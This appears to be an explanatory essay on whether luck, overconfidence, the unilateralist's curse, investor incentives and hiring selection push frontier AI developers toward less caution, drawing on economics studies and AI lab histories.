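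The evidence from real careers is mixed. Liu and Tsay describe a separate analysis of 8,297 acts in the Billboard 100 chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak no higher than 40 to 45 on average, while those that peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted follow-up. The study that Oikofuge discusses compared the earnings of 49,000 Swedish men with their scores on a cognitive test taken for military service. Average scores rose with pay up to about 600,000 kronor a year (roughly €60,000) and then levelled off, with a slight dip at the very top, though the highest earners still scored above average.

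Luck can still determine which firms survive after long competition. In *When More Selection Is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated 50 firms, half of them highly skilled at the start, and replaced the worst-performing tenth in every period. Each firm's performance was its skill plus a luck term that it drew on entry and kept. The share of skilled firms kept rising when luck followed a bell curve. With a long-tailed distribution, the share rose at first but eventually fell back to about half, because only firms with extraordinary luck survived for long. If firms drew new luck in every period, selection worked well with either distribution.

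Long survival at the frontier would therefore be good evidence of ability only if a developer had to succeed repeatedly under new conditions. It would be weaker evidence if early luck, such as a large investment or a popular first product, had funded everything since.

These studies are about ability, and a less able developer is not necessarily less cautious. They are relevant to the claim about AI mainly because successes that owed much to chance may lead outsiders to trust a developer's judgement about danger.

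### Promotion and overconfidence

The same logic can apply inside a company, where managers compete to become chief executive. *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance* (Goel and Thakor, 2008) models a board that wants to maximize the firm's value and promotes the manager with the best results. Overconfident managers underestimate risk and so unknowingly take more of it, which makes an overconfident manager more likely than a rational one to achieve the highest payoff. The board then promotes that manager, even though overconfidence sometimes leads to investments that destroy value.

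This need not be a mistake by the board. Chief executives in the model are too averse to risk, so moderate overconfidence raises the firm's value by offsetting their caution. Too much overconfidence lowers that value, and the board fires chief executives at both extremes. *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection*, a working paper that builds on the model, reports that overconfident chief executives are disproportionately common in innovative industries. That fits the model, but innovative firms may also deliberately seek out overconfident people, or those people may prefer to work there.

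Promotion contests could thus fill the top of an industry with people who misjudge risk rather than like it. But OpenAI and Anthropic have had chief executives who co-founded the company and did not rise through such an internal contest. For them, any similar sorting would have to happen when investors choose which founders to back.

### Bold bets and lax safety

Most of the gambles that put a company at the top of a technology ranking risk its own money. A developer might spend most of its capital on computing power, or bet on a training method that its rivals consider hopeless. If the bet fails, investors lose money and staff lose their jobs, but people outside the company need not be in any more danger. Some bets may even make the technology safer, for instance if the unusual method produces a model that is easier to inspect.

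The example with a hundred teams shows how much depends on this distinction. Let *d* be the average caution of gamblers minus that of steady teams, and suppose that caution has no effect of its own on results. The winner's expected caution then differs from the field's average by

(0.68 − 0.10) × *d*

because gamblers win 68% of the time but make up 10% of the field. If gamblers are as careful about safety as everyone else, *d* is zero and the winner is no less cautious than average, however strongly the contest favours gambling. If they are half a standard deviation less careful, the winner is expected to be about 0.29 standard deviations below average.

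A company takes both kinds of gamble at once when success and harm depend on the same unknowns. If it trains a model in a way nobody has tried, it may be unable to predict what the model will be able to do or how it will behave. The same experiment could then lead to a breakthrough, an accident or both, but only a breakthrough counts in the contest.

Selection for companies willing to take on large debts can also create the same pressure as a close rival, even on leaders who would otherwise have waited. A company that has borrowed heavily to buy computing power may have to release a product before its loans fall due, and may cut testing to do so.

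A third link is that, in Goel and Thakor's model, overconfident chief executives invest too little in gathering information before they act. Safety testing is largely a way of gathering information, so executives who are too sure that a technical bet will work may also be too sure that the resulting product is safe. This extends the model beyond the corporate investments it was built for, and it assumes that overconfidence about technical success carries over to judgements about safety.

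The strength of this mechanism depends on how many independent gambles there were at the start. Only a few companies can now afford to train a frontier model, and in a field of ten with one gambler, the gambler wins only about a quarter of the time. But the relevant field may be the much larger set of research groups and start-ups that existed before the current leaders pulled ahead. If most of those groups bet on the same method, though, they would have succeeded or failed together, and their shared luck would not have changed their ranking.

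A company can also be lax about safety without taking a large technical risk. If it copies a leader's published methods a year later, it faces little technical uncertainty, but it can still release the result without testing it.

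## When the most optimistic judge acts first

Actors can also sort themselves by what they believe, even if they all want the same thing and none is especially willing to take risks. Suppose several people can each act alone to take a step that would affect everyone, and each cares only about the common good. If the step is a bad one, most of them may see that and hold back, but it will still go ahead if one person misjudges it. Such steps therefore happen too often, because the most optimistic judgement decides. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

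If the curse applies to AI, the whole frontier could fill up with sincere optimists, much like the company in the earlier hiring example.

### Ten fair judges and one bad idea

In the model, each actor estimates the value of the step to everyone and takes the step if the estimate is above zero. Each estimate equals the true value plus an independent random error, which is as likely to be negative as positive.

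Suppose the true value is −1, so the step does more harm than good, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An actor takes the step only if its error is greater than +1, which has a probability *p* of about 0.16. All *n* actors hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

chance that someone takes the step = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

This probability is 16% for one actor, 58% for five and 82% for ten. It rises because a larger group has more chances for one actor to be badly wrong, even though each actor's judgment is no worse.

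| True value of the step | One actor takes it | At least one of five | At least one of ten | Average overestimate among those who act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 21% | 2.37 |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 82% | 1.53 |
| 0 | 50% | 97% | 99.9% | 0.80 |
| +1 | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.29 |

The last column isn't in the paper but follows from the same assumptions. When the true value is −1, those who act overestimate it by 1.53 on average, so they sincerely think the step is worth about +0.53. Even when the step is good, those who act overestimate it slightly, because those with the lowest estimates stay out. Extra actors do no harm when the step is good, because they make it less likely that everyone misses a good idea.

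The overestimate is small when nearly everyone who could act does, and large when few do. How strongly frontier developers were selected for their beliefs therefore depends partly on how many others could have built such models but chose not to.

If actors also differed in risk tolerance as much as they did in their estimates, and the two were independent, the difference between those who acted and the rest would be due equally to risk tolerance and to error in their estimates.

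Someone who is too optimistic about one decision won't necessarily be too optimistic about the next. If the errors in each decision were unrelated, someone who had wrongly founded a laboratory would judge the release of its first model as well as anyone else. If the errors in two such decisions have a correlation of *r*, a person who took the first step when its true value was −1 will overestimate the value of the second by *r* × 1.53 on average, or 0.76 if the correlation is 0.5. General views about AI probably carry over from one decision to the next, so some of the original optimism should persist.

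### What experienced bidders do

The winner's curse in economics is a closely related problem. When several companies bid for an oil field that is worth the same to all of them, and each has only a rough estimate of how much oil the field holds, the highest bidder tends to be the one that overestimated most. With five bidders whose errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, the highest estimate is on average 1.16 standard deviations too high. Unlike the actors in the other model, who want to benefit everyone, a bidder wants a profit for itself. It also bears the loss from its own mistake, which gives it a reason to learn, while much of the harm from a mistaken unilateral step falls on other people.

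A rational bidder bids less than its estimate because winning would suggest that the estimate was too high. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a similar adjustment for unilateral decisions, in which an actor asks how good the step is likely to be if everyone else who could take it has decided against it. In their example, the step's true value is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor should then act only on an estimate above 0.54 if there are two actors, or above 1 if there are four. With four actors, this rule reduces the chance that at least one takes a step worth −1 from 50% to 9%, while the chance that at least one takes a step worth +1 is still 94%.

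The essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that the curse afflicts only irrational actors. In its example, 15 scientists must each decide whether to publish a paper that is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and each has an impression that is right 75% of the time. If everyone with a favourable impression published, a harmful paper would come out 99% of the time. But that is not an equilibrium, because a scientist's choice matters only if all the others have stayed silent, and their silence would be strong evidence against publishing. There is an equilibrium in which a scientist with a favourable impression publishes only about 15% of the time. A harmful paper then comes out 43% of the time, and a beneficial one stays unpublished 18% of the time. So rationality weakens the curse considerably, but the scientists would do much better by pooling their impressions,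 since a majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

People seem to manage only part of this. The essay cites research that found impressively rational bidding by firms in US federal auctions. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested unilateral decisions directly in eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including AI researchers, doctors and elected policymakers. In one game, a group opens box A unless any member insists on box B. Only one box holds a prize, and each member has a private clue of known reliability. Baldava's *Unilateralist* recreated this game as a computer simulation.

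Lewis and colleagues found that people usually imposed the risky option too often, acting when their information made it look only slightly better. People also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which reduced the excess when only a few of them could act and they knew the stakes were high. The frontier of AI fits both conditions, which is a reason to expect less of the curse there than the formula implies. However, a developer may fear sole responsibility less if it expects a rival to take the same step within months.

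### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who act for the common good in such a situation should lower their chance of acting alone until, on average, the group no longer acts too often. They describe three ways to do this.

One remedy is to share data and reasoning before anyone decides. Another is for actors to adjust their own beliefs, as the rational bidder does. The third is moral deference, in which actors keep their opinions but let the group decide (in the paper's words, "comply in action, defy in thought"). Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because height has nothing to do with optimism. A majority vote does better, because one person's error can't decide the outcome alone. Actors who can't communicate can try to imagine how such a vote would go.

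Biologists did something similar in 1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to take a step only because they thought it a bad idea and so never developed the ability. A vote that excludes them is biased towards taking the step. A vote among frontier AI companies would have this flaw, because it would leave out everyone who had declined on principle to build frontier models. It could stop the most optimistic company from deciding for the rest, but it would not correct any optimism that all the companies shared when they entered the field.

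The curse also works in reverse when everyone has to agree, since the actor with the lowest opinion of a plan can then block it. Bostrom and colleagues cite vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. A joint pause in AI development could fail in the same way if it required every leading developer to agree.

### Has acting alone mostly done good?

In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, released a dozen or two European rabbits for sport and "a touch of home". Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues use the case to illustrate the curse, but they concede that history may not support their principle overall, since much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries disapproved. The principle seems to imply that Daniel Ellsberg should not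 have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret US history of the Vietnam War, because most colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. In an earlier version of the argument, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas admitted that the same reasoning would have silenced Galileo, which they called "embarrassing".

They offer several replies. People may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget the failures. A wider electorate might have voted for Ellsberg's leak. Past societies may also have been so deferential to authority that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of dissent. In the working paper, they add that humanity may have made one long bet on science and been lucky. If the good record was luck, people should adopt the principle now, but if the curse was offsetting too much deference, adopting the principle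 could make things worse wherever that deference survives.

The forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes the concession further, arguing that conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissenters already hold people back, so a general principle of conformity would only slow progress. Its examples of good unilateralists include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who campaigned for doctors to wash their hands.

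These examples are weak evidence against the model. One reply to the essay pointed out that the people who disagreed with Galileo and Ellsberg did not share their idea of the common good. Tubman's opponents were not impartial judges who happened to make a mistake. The essay also praises Stanislav Petrov, but this Soviet officer is famous for not passing on a false missile alarm in 1983, which would hardly have violated a principle against rash action. And even if most unilateral acts do good, a few irreversible disasters could outweigh them. The essay makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where it says people widely understand the dangers. AI does not fit that exception well, because the people who build it disagree about how dangerous it is. Another reply suggested the rule "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally," which keeps the benefits of dissent.

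In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Stuart Armstrong (2016), who also co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, accepted the argument but doubted that it often matters. He argued that institutions already catch many of the errors. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to detect such problems. He added that entrepreneurs are useful to society even though most of their ideas fail. He thought the curse was most serious for rare but extreme harms, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he placed "future—not current" AI in all three groups.

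The test implied by the drug example is whether anyone else can catch a mistake after the optimist acts. For AI, the answer depends on the decision.

### Founding, training and releasing

Founding a laboratory passes Armstrong's test fairly well. Many people could try it without anyone's permission, but a new company does little harm by existing, and others can refuse to fund it, work for it or buy from it. A mistaken founder can also close the company. If the founders' optimism lasts, the longer-term effect is that optimists make later decisions.

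Training a frontier model fits the theory less well. Few organizations can afford it, so *n* is small. They also read much of the same research and watch one another, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. With ten actors, the chance that at least one takes a step worth −1 is 82% if their errors are independent and about 54% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. But a shared error could mislead all of them at once.

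The value of training a model also depends on what rivals do, which the theory leaves out. Several developers may each correctly believe that a dangerous model is coming anyway and that it would be better for a careful company to build it. Any bad result would then come from a race rather than from the curse.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether developers want everyone to slow down. A company that went ahead only because it thought AI development was going well would have little reason to want that. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, as of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework that could slow development. The signatories acknowledged that no single laboratory could realistically hold back alone. OpenAI's chief executive,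 Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording. The signatories may not be typical of their companies, but support for such a framework is hard to explain if optimism alone drives the frontier.

Not all insiders sound optimistic. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted one who believed that Anthropic was trying its best but said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to ensure that AI far more capable than humans does what people intend. Such a person could still overestimate the net value of continuing, because the model's estimate covers benefits as well as risks.

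The mistaken belief can also be about a rival. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction could cause an enormous explosion, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that the German threat was smaller than it had seemed. An AI developer with a realistic view of the technology could likewise act because it overestimates its competitors.

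The theory fits best when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone who has the weights can publish them, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that there is no way to withdraw every copy once they are public. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends rigorous cost-benefit analysis before each release, along with independent evaluation of risky models. If better analysis halved the standard deviation of the errors, the chance that at least one of ten actors takes a step worth −1 would fall from 82% to 21%, a larger drop than removing eight of the ten would achieve. But if each developer relied only on its own analysis, the most favourable analysis would still determine whether the weights were released.

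Something close to this happened in 2019. OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) records that students at the Technical University of Munich and Brown University independently copied the model and reached opposite decisions about publishing it. Connor Leahy, the student in Munich, kept his copy private. He explained in *Addendum* that even an imperfect copy might save someone else much of the computing needed to build a better one. At Brown, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published theirs. They argued in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had copied the model with about $50,000 of computing, so many others could too, and that public models would help people detect machine-written text.

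The more optimistic of the two judged correctly, as far as anyone could tell at the time. When OpenAI released the full model that November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The episode therefore shows beliefs determining who acts, but it doesn't show the harm that the theory predicts. It also shows that a release can be partly reversible until the last step. OpenAI had published progressively larger versions of GPT-2, and said in August that misuse of an intermediate version could change its plans for the largest.

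A later release shows why the first developer to publish matters most. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested the larger one on practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, but that open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed about as well as gpt-oss. Once similar open models exist, each further release adds less danger, so a cautious developer can reasonably approve a release that it would have refused to make first.

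However, developers sometimes release models for reasons other than the common good. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) attributes releases to both ideology, such as a commitment to open science, and commercial or national strategy. A company that publishes weights to weaken a competitor may have estimated the risk to the public accurately, and pooling its evidence with other developers would not change its decision.

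## Founders and their investors

Starting an AI company usually means giving up a secure income for a venture that will probably fail. If that deters cautious people more than others, AI companies could be less cautious than the wider field before they have trained a model. Most research on this question is about founders of ordinary businesses.

### Do founders tolerate more risk?

Entrepreneurs appear more tolerant of risk when researchers ask them about it than when researchers watch them gamble. *Entrepreneurs Under Uncertainty* (Holm, Opper and Nee, 2013) lists 18 earlier comparisons of risk-taking. Entrepreneurs were more tolerant of risk in 11 of the 13 surveys but in none of the five experiments. However, each experiment included only 15 to 42 entrepreneurs, so the experiments could easily have missed a modest difference.

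Pooling studies has not settled whether entrepreneurs are more willing to take risks than managers. Stewart and Roth (2001) combined 12 studies and concluded that entrepreneurs were. Miner and Raju (2004) added 14 studies that the earlier analysis had left out. According to *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship* (Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag, 2016), Miner and Raju concluded that the role of risk-taking in entrepreneurship remained unresolved. More studies of the same kind would not help much if surveys and gambles measure different things.

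*Risk attitudes and personality traits of entrepreneurs and venture team members* (Kerr, Kerr and Dalton, 2019) used both methods on 999 people at CIC, a company that rents space to start-ups and corporate laboratories in Boston, Cambridge and St. Louis. Respondents rated how much they enjoyed taking risks, in general and with money. They also chose between a $5 gift card and a ticket in a draw for a $2,000 card. Compared with employees who had never filed a patent, founders scored 22% to 41% higher, depending on the measure, and chief executives and other leaders who had not founded a company scored 13% to 24% higher.

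The gap between founders and these other leaders was smallest for the draw, the only measure that did not rely on self-reports. But the draw may have measured a liking for long shots, since most respondents preferred a ticket to the $5 card even though a ticket was worth only $2 on average. Kerr and colleagues also point out that starting a company may itself make people more comfortable with risk.

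Koudstaal and colleagues compared 910 Dutch entrepreneurs with 397 managers and 981 other employees. They measured risk aversion separately from loss aversion, which is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. To measure risk aversion, they gave each person ten choices between a guaranteed sum, which rose from €25 to €250, and a coin flip for €300 or nothing. People who dislike risk settle for a smaller guaranteed sum. To measure loss aversion, they offered coin flips that could win the player €6 or lose them between €1 and €10. A few randomly selected participants played one of their choices for real money.

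The table converts the published averages into standard deviations.

| Measure | Entrepreneurs' extra tolerance compared with managers | Compared with employees |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness to take risks | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Gambles that could only win money | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Gambles that could lose money | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Entrepreneurs thought of themselves as much bolder than managers, but in gambles without losses the two groups behaved almost identically. Entrepreneurs were slightly less loss averse, a difference that held up in a second experiment with 1,931 people. In one task, half of the participants could sell a bread tray they had been promised, and the others could buy one. Entrepreneurs asked for €9.46 on average and managers for €11.56, but their buying prices did not differ significantly. Entrepreneurs also accepted more coin flips that could win €300 or lose as much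 as €350. The groups did not differ when all possible outcomes were gains or all were losses.

Founders of AI companies may be unlike the average Dutch entrepreneur, since 17% of the entrepreneurs in the first experiment had no employees. Owners of incorporated firms are a closer match, and they were less risk-averse than managers even in gambles without losses. But they did not differ significantly from the managers who were chief executives, though the sample included only 66 of them.

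Holm and colleagues ran a larger experiment than any on their list, with 700 heads of private firms in China's Yangzi delta and 200 other residents. More than three-quarters of the business leaders had founded or co-founded their firms. The business leaders were no more willing than the other residents to take gambles, whether or not they knew the odds. All the firms had survived for at least three years, and Holm and colleagues suggest that the market may already have removed the most imprudent owners. The results are therefore better evidence about who stays in business than about who enters it.

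### Optimism and a taste for competition

The Chinese business leaders did differ from their neighbours when the outcome depended on other people. They were more willing to let a stranger, rather than a random device, decide how to divide some money. They were also keener to compete against several opponents, by about 0.37 standard deviations, but this difference became clear only after the researchers adjusted for income, education and family background.

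Holm and colleagues concluded that the business leaders liked competition for its own sake. Confidence does not explain their willingness to compete, because they expected 48.1% of the others to outscore them, nearly the same as the 48.9% that the other residents expected. Someone who likes competition might join an AI race, and be reluctant to leave it, without being unusually tolerant of risk.

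An experiment published by Camerer and Lovallo in 1999 points to optimism rather than risk tolerance. Participants decided whether to enter a market in which their earnings depended on their rank among the entrants. Rank was based on chance in some rounds and on skill in others. According to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, entrants together earned an average of $16.87 a round when rank depended on chance but lost an average of $1.56 when it depended on skill, because more people entered. They seem to have overrated their skill relative to that of the other entrants.

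Most of the experiment's sessions included only men, as Danková and Servátka (2019) point out in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*. The experiment also didn't compare founders with anyone else, so it shows how optimists could crowd into a market but not that real founders are more optimistic than other people.

Surveys of founders find a lot of optimism. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg reported in 1988 that 81% of 2,994 entrepreneurs gave their own business at least a 70% chance of success, but only 39% gave businesses like theirs odds that high. These entrepreneurs had already committed themselves, which may have made them more optimistic. Kerr and colleagues found that founders were more confident than other leaders in their own ability to complete tasks.

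On this evidence, founders differ from managers mainly in how they feel about losses, competition and their own abilities. None of the studies measured willingness to endanger other people. If that willingness had a correlation of 0.3 with tolerance for risking one's own money, the gap of 0.27 standard deviations between Dutch entrepreneurs and employees would imply a difference of only 0.08 standard deviations in willingness to endanger others. The founders of the leading AI companies could be far more extreme, but general research on entrepreneurs gives little reason to assume so.

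Kerr and colleagues found little correlation between the traits of a company's leaders and those of its employees, so a very bold founder may not have equally bold staff.

### Why investors pay for long shots

Few founders can pay for a frontier model themselves, so investors help decide who gets to build one. Investors have reason to prefer bold founders, even if founders in general are no bolder than other people.

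Venture capital funds buy shares in many young companies and expect most of them to fail. Under limited liability, a fund can lose no more than it invested in each company, but its potential gain has no cap, so a few great successes can pay for all the failures.

Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 50 companies. A steady company would return $12 million for certain. A bold company would have a 4% chance of returning $400 million and would otherwise return nothing, for an average of $16 million. Fifty bold companies would therefore return $800 million on average, compared with $600 million from fifty steady ones. If the bold companies' fortunes are independent, the chance that all fifty fail is only 13%.

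A founder has only one company, and the bold plan has a 96% chance of failure, so most people would probably choose the steady plan. The fund therefore does better with founders who don't mind the odds, or who wrongly think the odds are good. Kerr and colleagues saw signs of this pattern at CIC, where leaders whose companies had raised more than $250,000 in venture capital seemed more tolerant of risk. They warned that the difference could also reflect which companies had survived.

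Suppose that each bold company also has a 2% chance, unrelated to its commercial prospects, of an accident that destroys it and costs outsiders $1 billion. This risk lowers the fund's average return from that company by $320,000, to $15.68 million, while outsiders lose $20 million on average. A court could order the ruined company to pay, but it would have no money left, and limited liability protects its shareholders.

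Suppose the company could rule out the accident through safety work that lowers its chance of success from 4% to 3.5%. Its average return would fall to $14 million, so the fund would prefer that the company skip the work.

| Average per bold company, in $ million | Without safety work | With safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the fund | 15.68 | 14 |
| Fund's profit after investing 10 | 5.68 | 4 |
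| Loss to outsiders | 20 | 0 |
| Net result for everyone | −14.32 | +4 |

Because most of the harm is an externality, the fund can prefer this without liking risk or underestimating the accident.

A larger catastrophe would change this calculation. If the accident also ruined the other 49 companies, the fund would lose another $15.7 million on average, as much as the bold company brings in. Investors with broad holdings therefore have a financial reason to fear a disaster that would hit the whole economy. That reason is weaker if they expect someone else to fund the company anyway.

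The same logic came up in a dispute about AI safety organizations. The online essay *AI safety undervalues founders*, by someone who helps run MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, argues that the field gives researchers too much status and founders too little. It describes the people most alert to catastrophic risk from AI as sceptical, risk-averse and drawn to theory, and says that a different type of person wins over investors and launches products. If so, the people who start companies would tend to be less worried about AI. The essay offers little evidence, however, and its author described it as mostly "hot takes".

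A commenter replied that founders of safety organizations should be risk-averse. For-profit investors can back risk-seekers because their losses are limited, but a safety organization can do as much harm as good. If each organization has a 4% chance of doing $400 million worth of good and a 4% chance of doing equal harm, funding fifty of them achieves nothing on average.

The author answered that most safety start-ups could do little damage, because so much effort already goes into advancing AI. But the author made an exception for anyone starting a frontier AI company, so the two sides largely agreed about the type of organization that matters here. The author also estimated that about 150 organizations were promoting AI safety. People who worry about AI evidently do start organizations, though few of these build frontier models.

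### How four laboratories began

Several founders of the leading AI companies talked about the danger of AI from the beginning, and so did some of the people who funded them. This doesn't fit the usual picture of investors backing bold founders who ignore the danger.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. The following year, in the interview with the extinction estimate quoted earlier, Legg put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50% and called AI his number one risk for the century. Most researchers at the time expected human-level AI much later.

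OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as its co-chairs. Shortly before, Altman had written that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", as quoted in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a May 2015 email made public through Musk's later lawsuit, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. OpenAI said at its launch that not needing to make a profit would let it focus on benefiting humanity. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

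OpenAI's first donors received no shares, so the arithmetic of venture capital can't explain how it started. That arithmetic is more relevant to 2019, when OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investors' money in exchange for a capped return, saying it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. A laboratory that relied on donations alone would probably have fallen behind. Organizations that refuse to answer to investors may therefore drop out for lack of capital, whatever their founders' attitude to risk.

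Former OpenAI employees, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, started Anthropic in 2021. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, the company said it was not confident the effects of AI would be good. It argued that some safety research is possible only on the most capable models, which gave it a reason to build them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded research on existential risk, led Anthropic's first big funding round, worth $124 million. He had also invested in DeepMind. An investor concerned about existential risk presumably takes harm to outsiders into account, unlike the fund in the example.

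Musk registered xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes his 2025 explanation that he had been "dragging [his] feet on AI" for fear of making the *Terminator* films real, then decided that it was happening anyway and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator.

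Founders write announcements to attract staff, money and public goodwill, so these statements are biased evidence of their motives. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that in 2015 an executive could raise tens of millions of dollars by calling AI a threat to the world, from funders who may have believed it more sincerely than the executive did. Even Altman's private email went to a potential donor known to fear AI.

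### Believing that advanced AI was possible

So many founders may have been worried partly because only people who took advanced AI seriously had any reason to build it. A sceptic and a believer might both think that human-level AI, once built, would carry a 20% chance of disaster. If the sceptic sees a 5% chance that anyone will build it within 20 years and the believer sees a 50% chance, their overall estimates of disaster are 1% and 10%.

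Two people might have the same risk tolerance and agree on how dangerous advanced AI would be, but disagree about how likely it is to be built. The one who thinks it more likely is more worried, but also has a much better reason to start a company, since the project looks far more likely to succeed. Founders selected in this way would sound more alarmed than the rest of the field and still go ahead. Researchers who asked them only for the overall chance of disaster could mistake them for people who knowingly accept greater danger. The researchers would need to ask separately how likely advanced AI is and how dangerous it would be.

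Warnings about AI can therefore lead people to build it, because an argument that AI could be dangerous also implies that it could work. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* gave an example from helping with recruitment at AI safety workshops from 2018 to 2020. The participant whose mind the commenter had most obviously changed left a job outside machine learning a few months later to help make OpenAI's models more capable.

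Belief in advanced AI can't be the whole explanation, because some people who shared it refused to build. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that some people in 2015 already thought that making superintelligence safe might be as hard as launching rockets, and that "None of them founded OpenAI." It says that AI companies were started by people who had persuaded themselves that everything would be fine, not by those who truly understood the threat.

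The book says its authors spoke to many of the founders beforehand. But if understanding the threat means agreeing with the authors, the claim is hard to test. It also fits poorly with what some founders have said. Legg's estimate of the chance of extinction went up to 50%, and the same page quotes Dario Amodei as putting the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. People who give such figures have not persuaded themselves that everything will be fine, though they may still be too optimistic. Even these critics attribute the founders' behaviour largely to the ordinary optimism of start-ups, and write that the difference with AI "isn't that there are especially reckless people at the helm".

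The record better supports the narrower claim that the founders believed advanced AI was coming whatever they did, and that some of them also believed they would handle it better than others would. Suppose a founder thinks the chance of disaster is 20% if only the existing laboratories continue, and 18% if the founder starts another. Even a very cautious founder could then see starting a company as a way to reduce risk.

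That belief is a bet on relative skill, and in Camerer and Lovallo's experiment such bets drew too many people into the market. Altman wanted an alternative to Google, and some of OpenAI's staff later left to start Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, left and started Safe Superintelligence. If many able people considered starting a company and those who most overrated themselves did it, the unilateralist's curse would apply. Each new company also adds a competitor, which in some of the race models leads every developer to take less care. A founder who expects to lower the risk from 20% to 18% may have left out that effect.

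## Who joins AI laboratories, who stays and who leaves

Founders are a tiny part of the leading AI companies, which now employ thousands of people. Their staff may differ from them in how bold or worried they are. Whether researchers are selected for risk tolerance depends on who applies to these companies, whom the companies hire and promote, and who later leaves.

The online essay that imagined a company staffed by people with low estimates of the risk suggests several ways this could happen without anyone planning it. For example, a company might underfund the people who study a danger until they quit. The essay argues that competition favours companies whose ordinary routines happen to protect profits in this way. It doesn't estimate how much any of this matters in practice, and it allows that the overall effect could even favour responsible behaviour.

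### Small differences that add up

Suppose that 2,000 researchers have the skills to work at a frontier company, and that half of them worry about a catastrophe from AI. Suppose also that the worried ones are a little less likely to apply, to get an offer and to stay. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Step | Worried | Not worried | Worried share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the skills | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
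| Apply (40% against 60%) | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Get hired (25% against 30%) | 100 | 180 | 36% |
| Stay three years (60% against 75%) | 60 | 135 | 31% |

In this example, the share of worried people falls from a half to less than a third, even though nobody wants fewer worried colleagues. Each step multiplies the ratio of worried to unworried people, here by ⅔, ⅚ and ⅘, for a combined factor of 0.44. If worried people instead applied one and a half times as often as the others, perhaps because they wanted to do safety research, this would exactly offset the other two steps.

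The OpenAI employee who commented on the essay called selective hiring "very real", but gave the example of people who take existential risk seriously and "just refuse to join". Those people make that choice themselves, so fairer interviews would not change it.

Hiring could also favour people who aren't worried about AI, even if nobody asks them about risk. Another commenter mentioned "culture fit", which would have this effect if interviewers counted enthusiasm for the product as part of it. Such explanations are hard to disprove, because someone who finds no bias in a company's hiring rules can always suggest a subtler bias.

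Status also affects what work people choose. The journalist Jasmine Sun told Qureshi that "doomer" has become an insult in Silicon Valley for people who want to slow AI down, and that it discourages impressionable young people from doing careful work. Sun thinks technical safety research has suffered less, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about AI's dangers.

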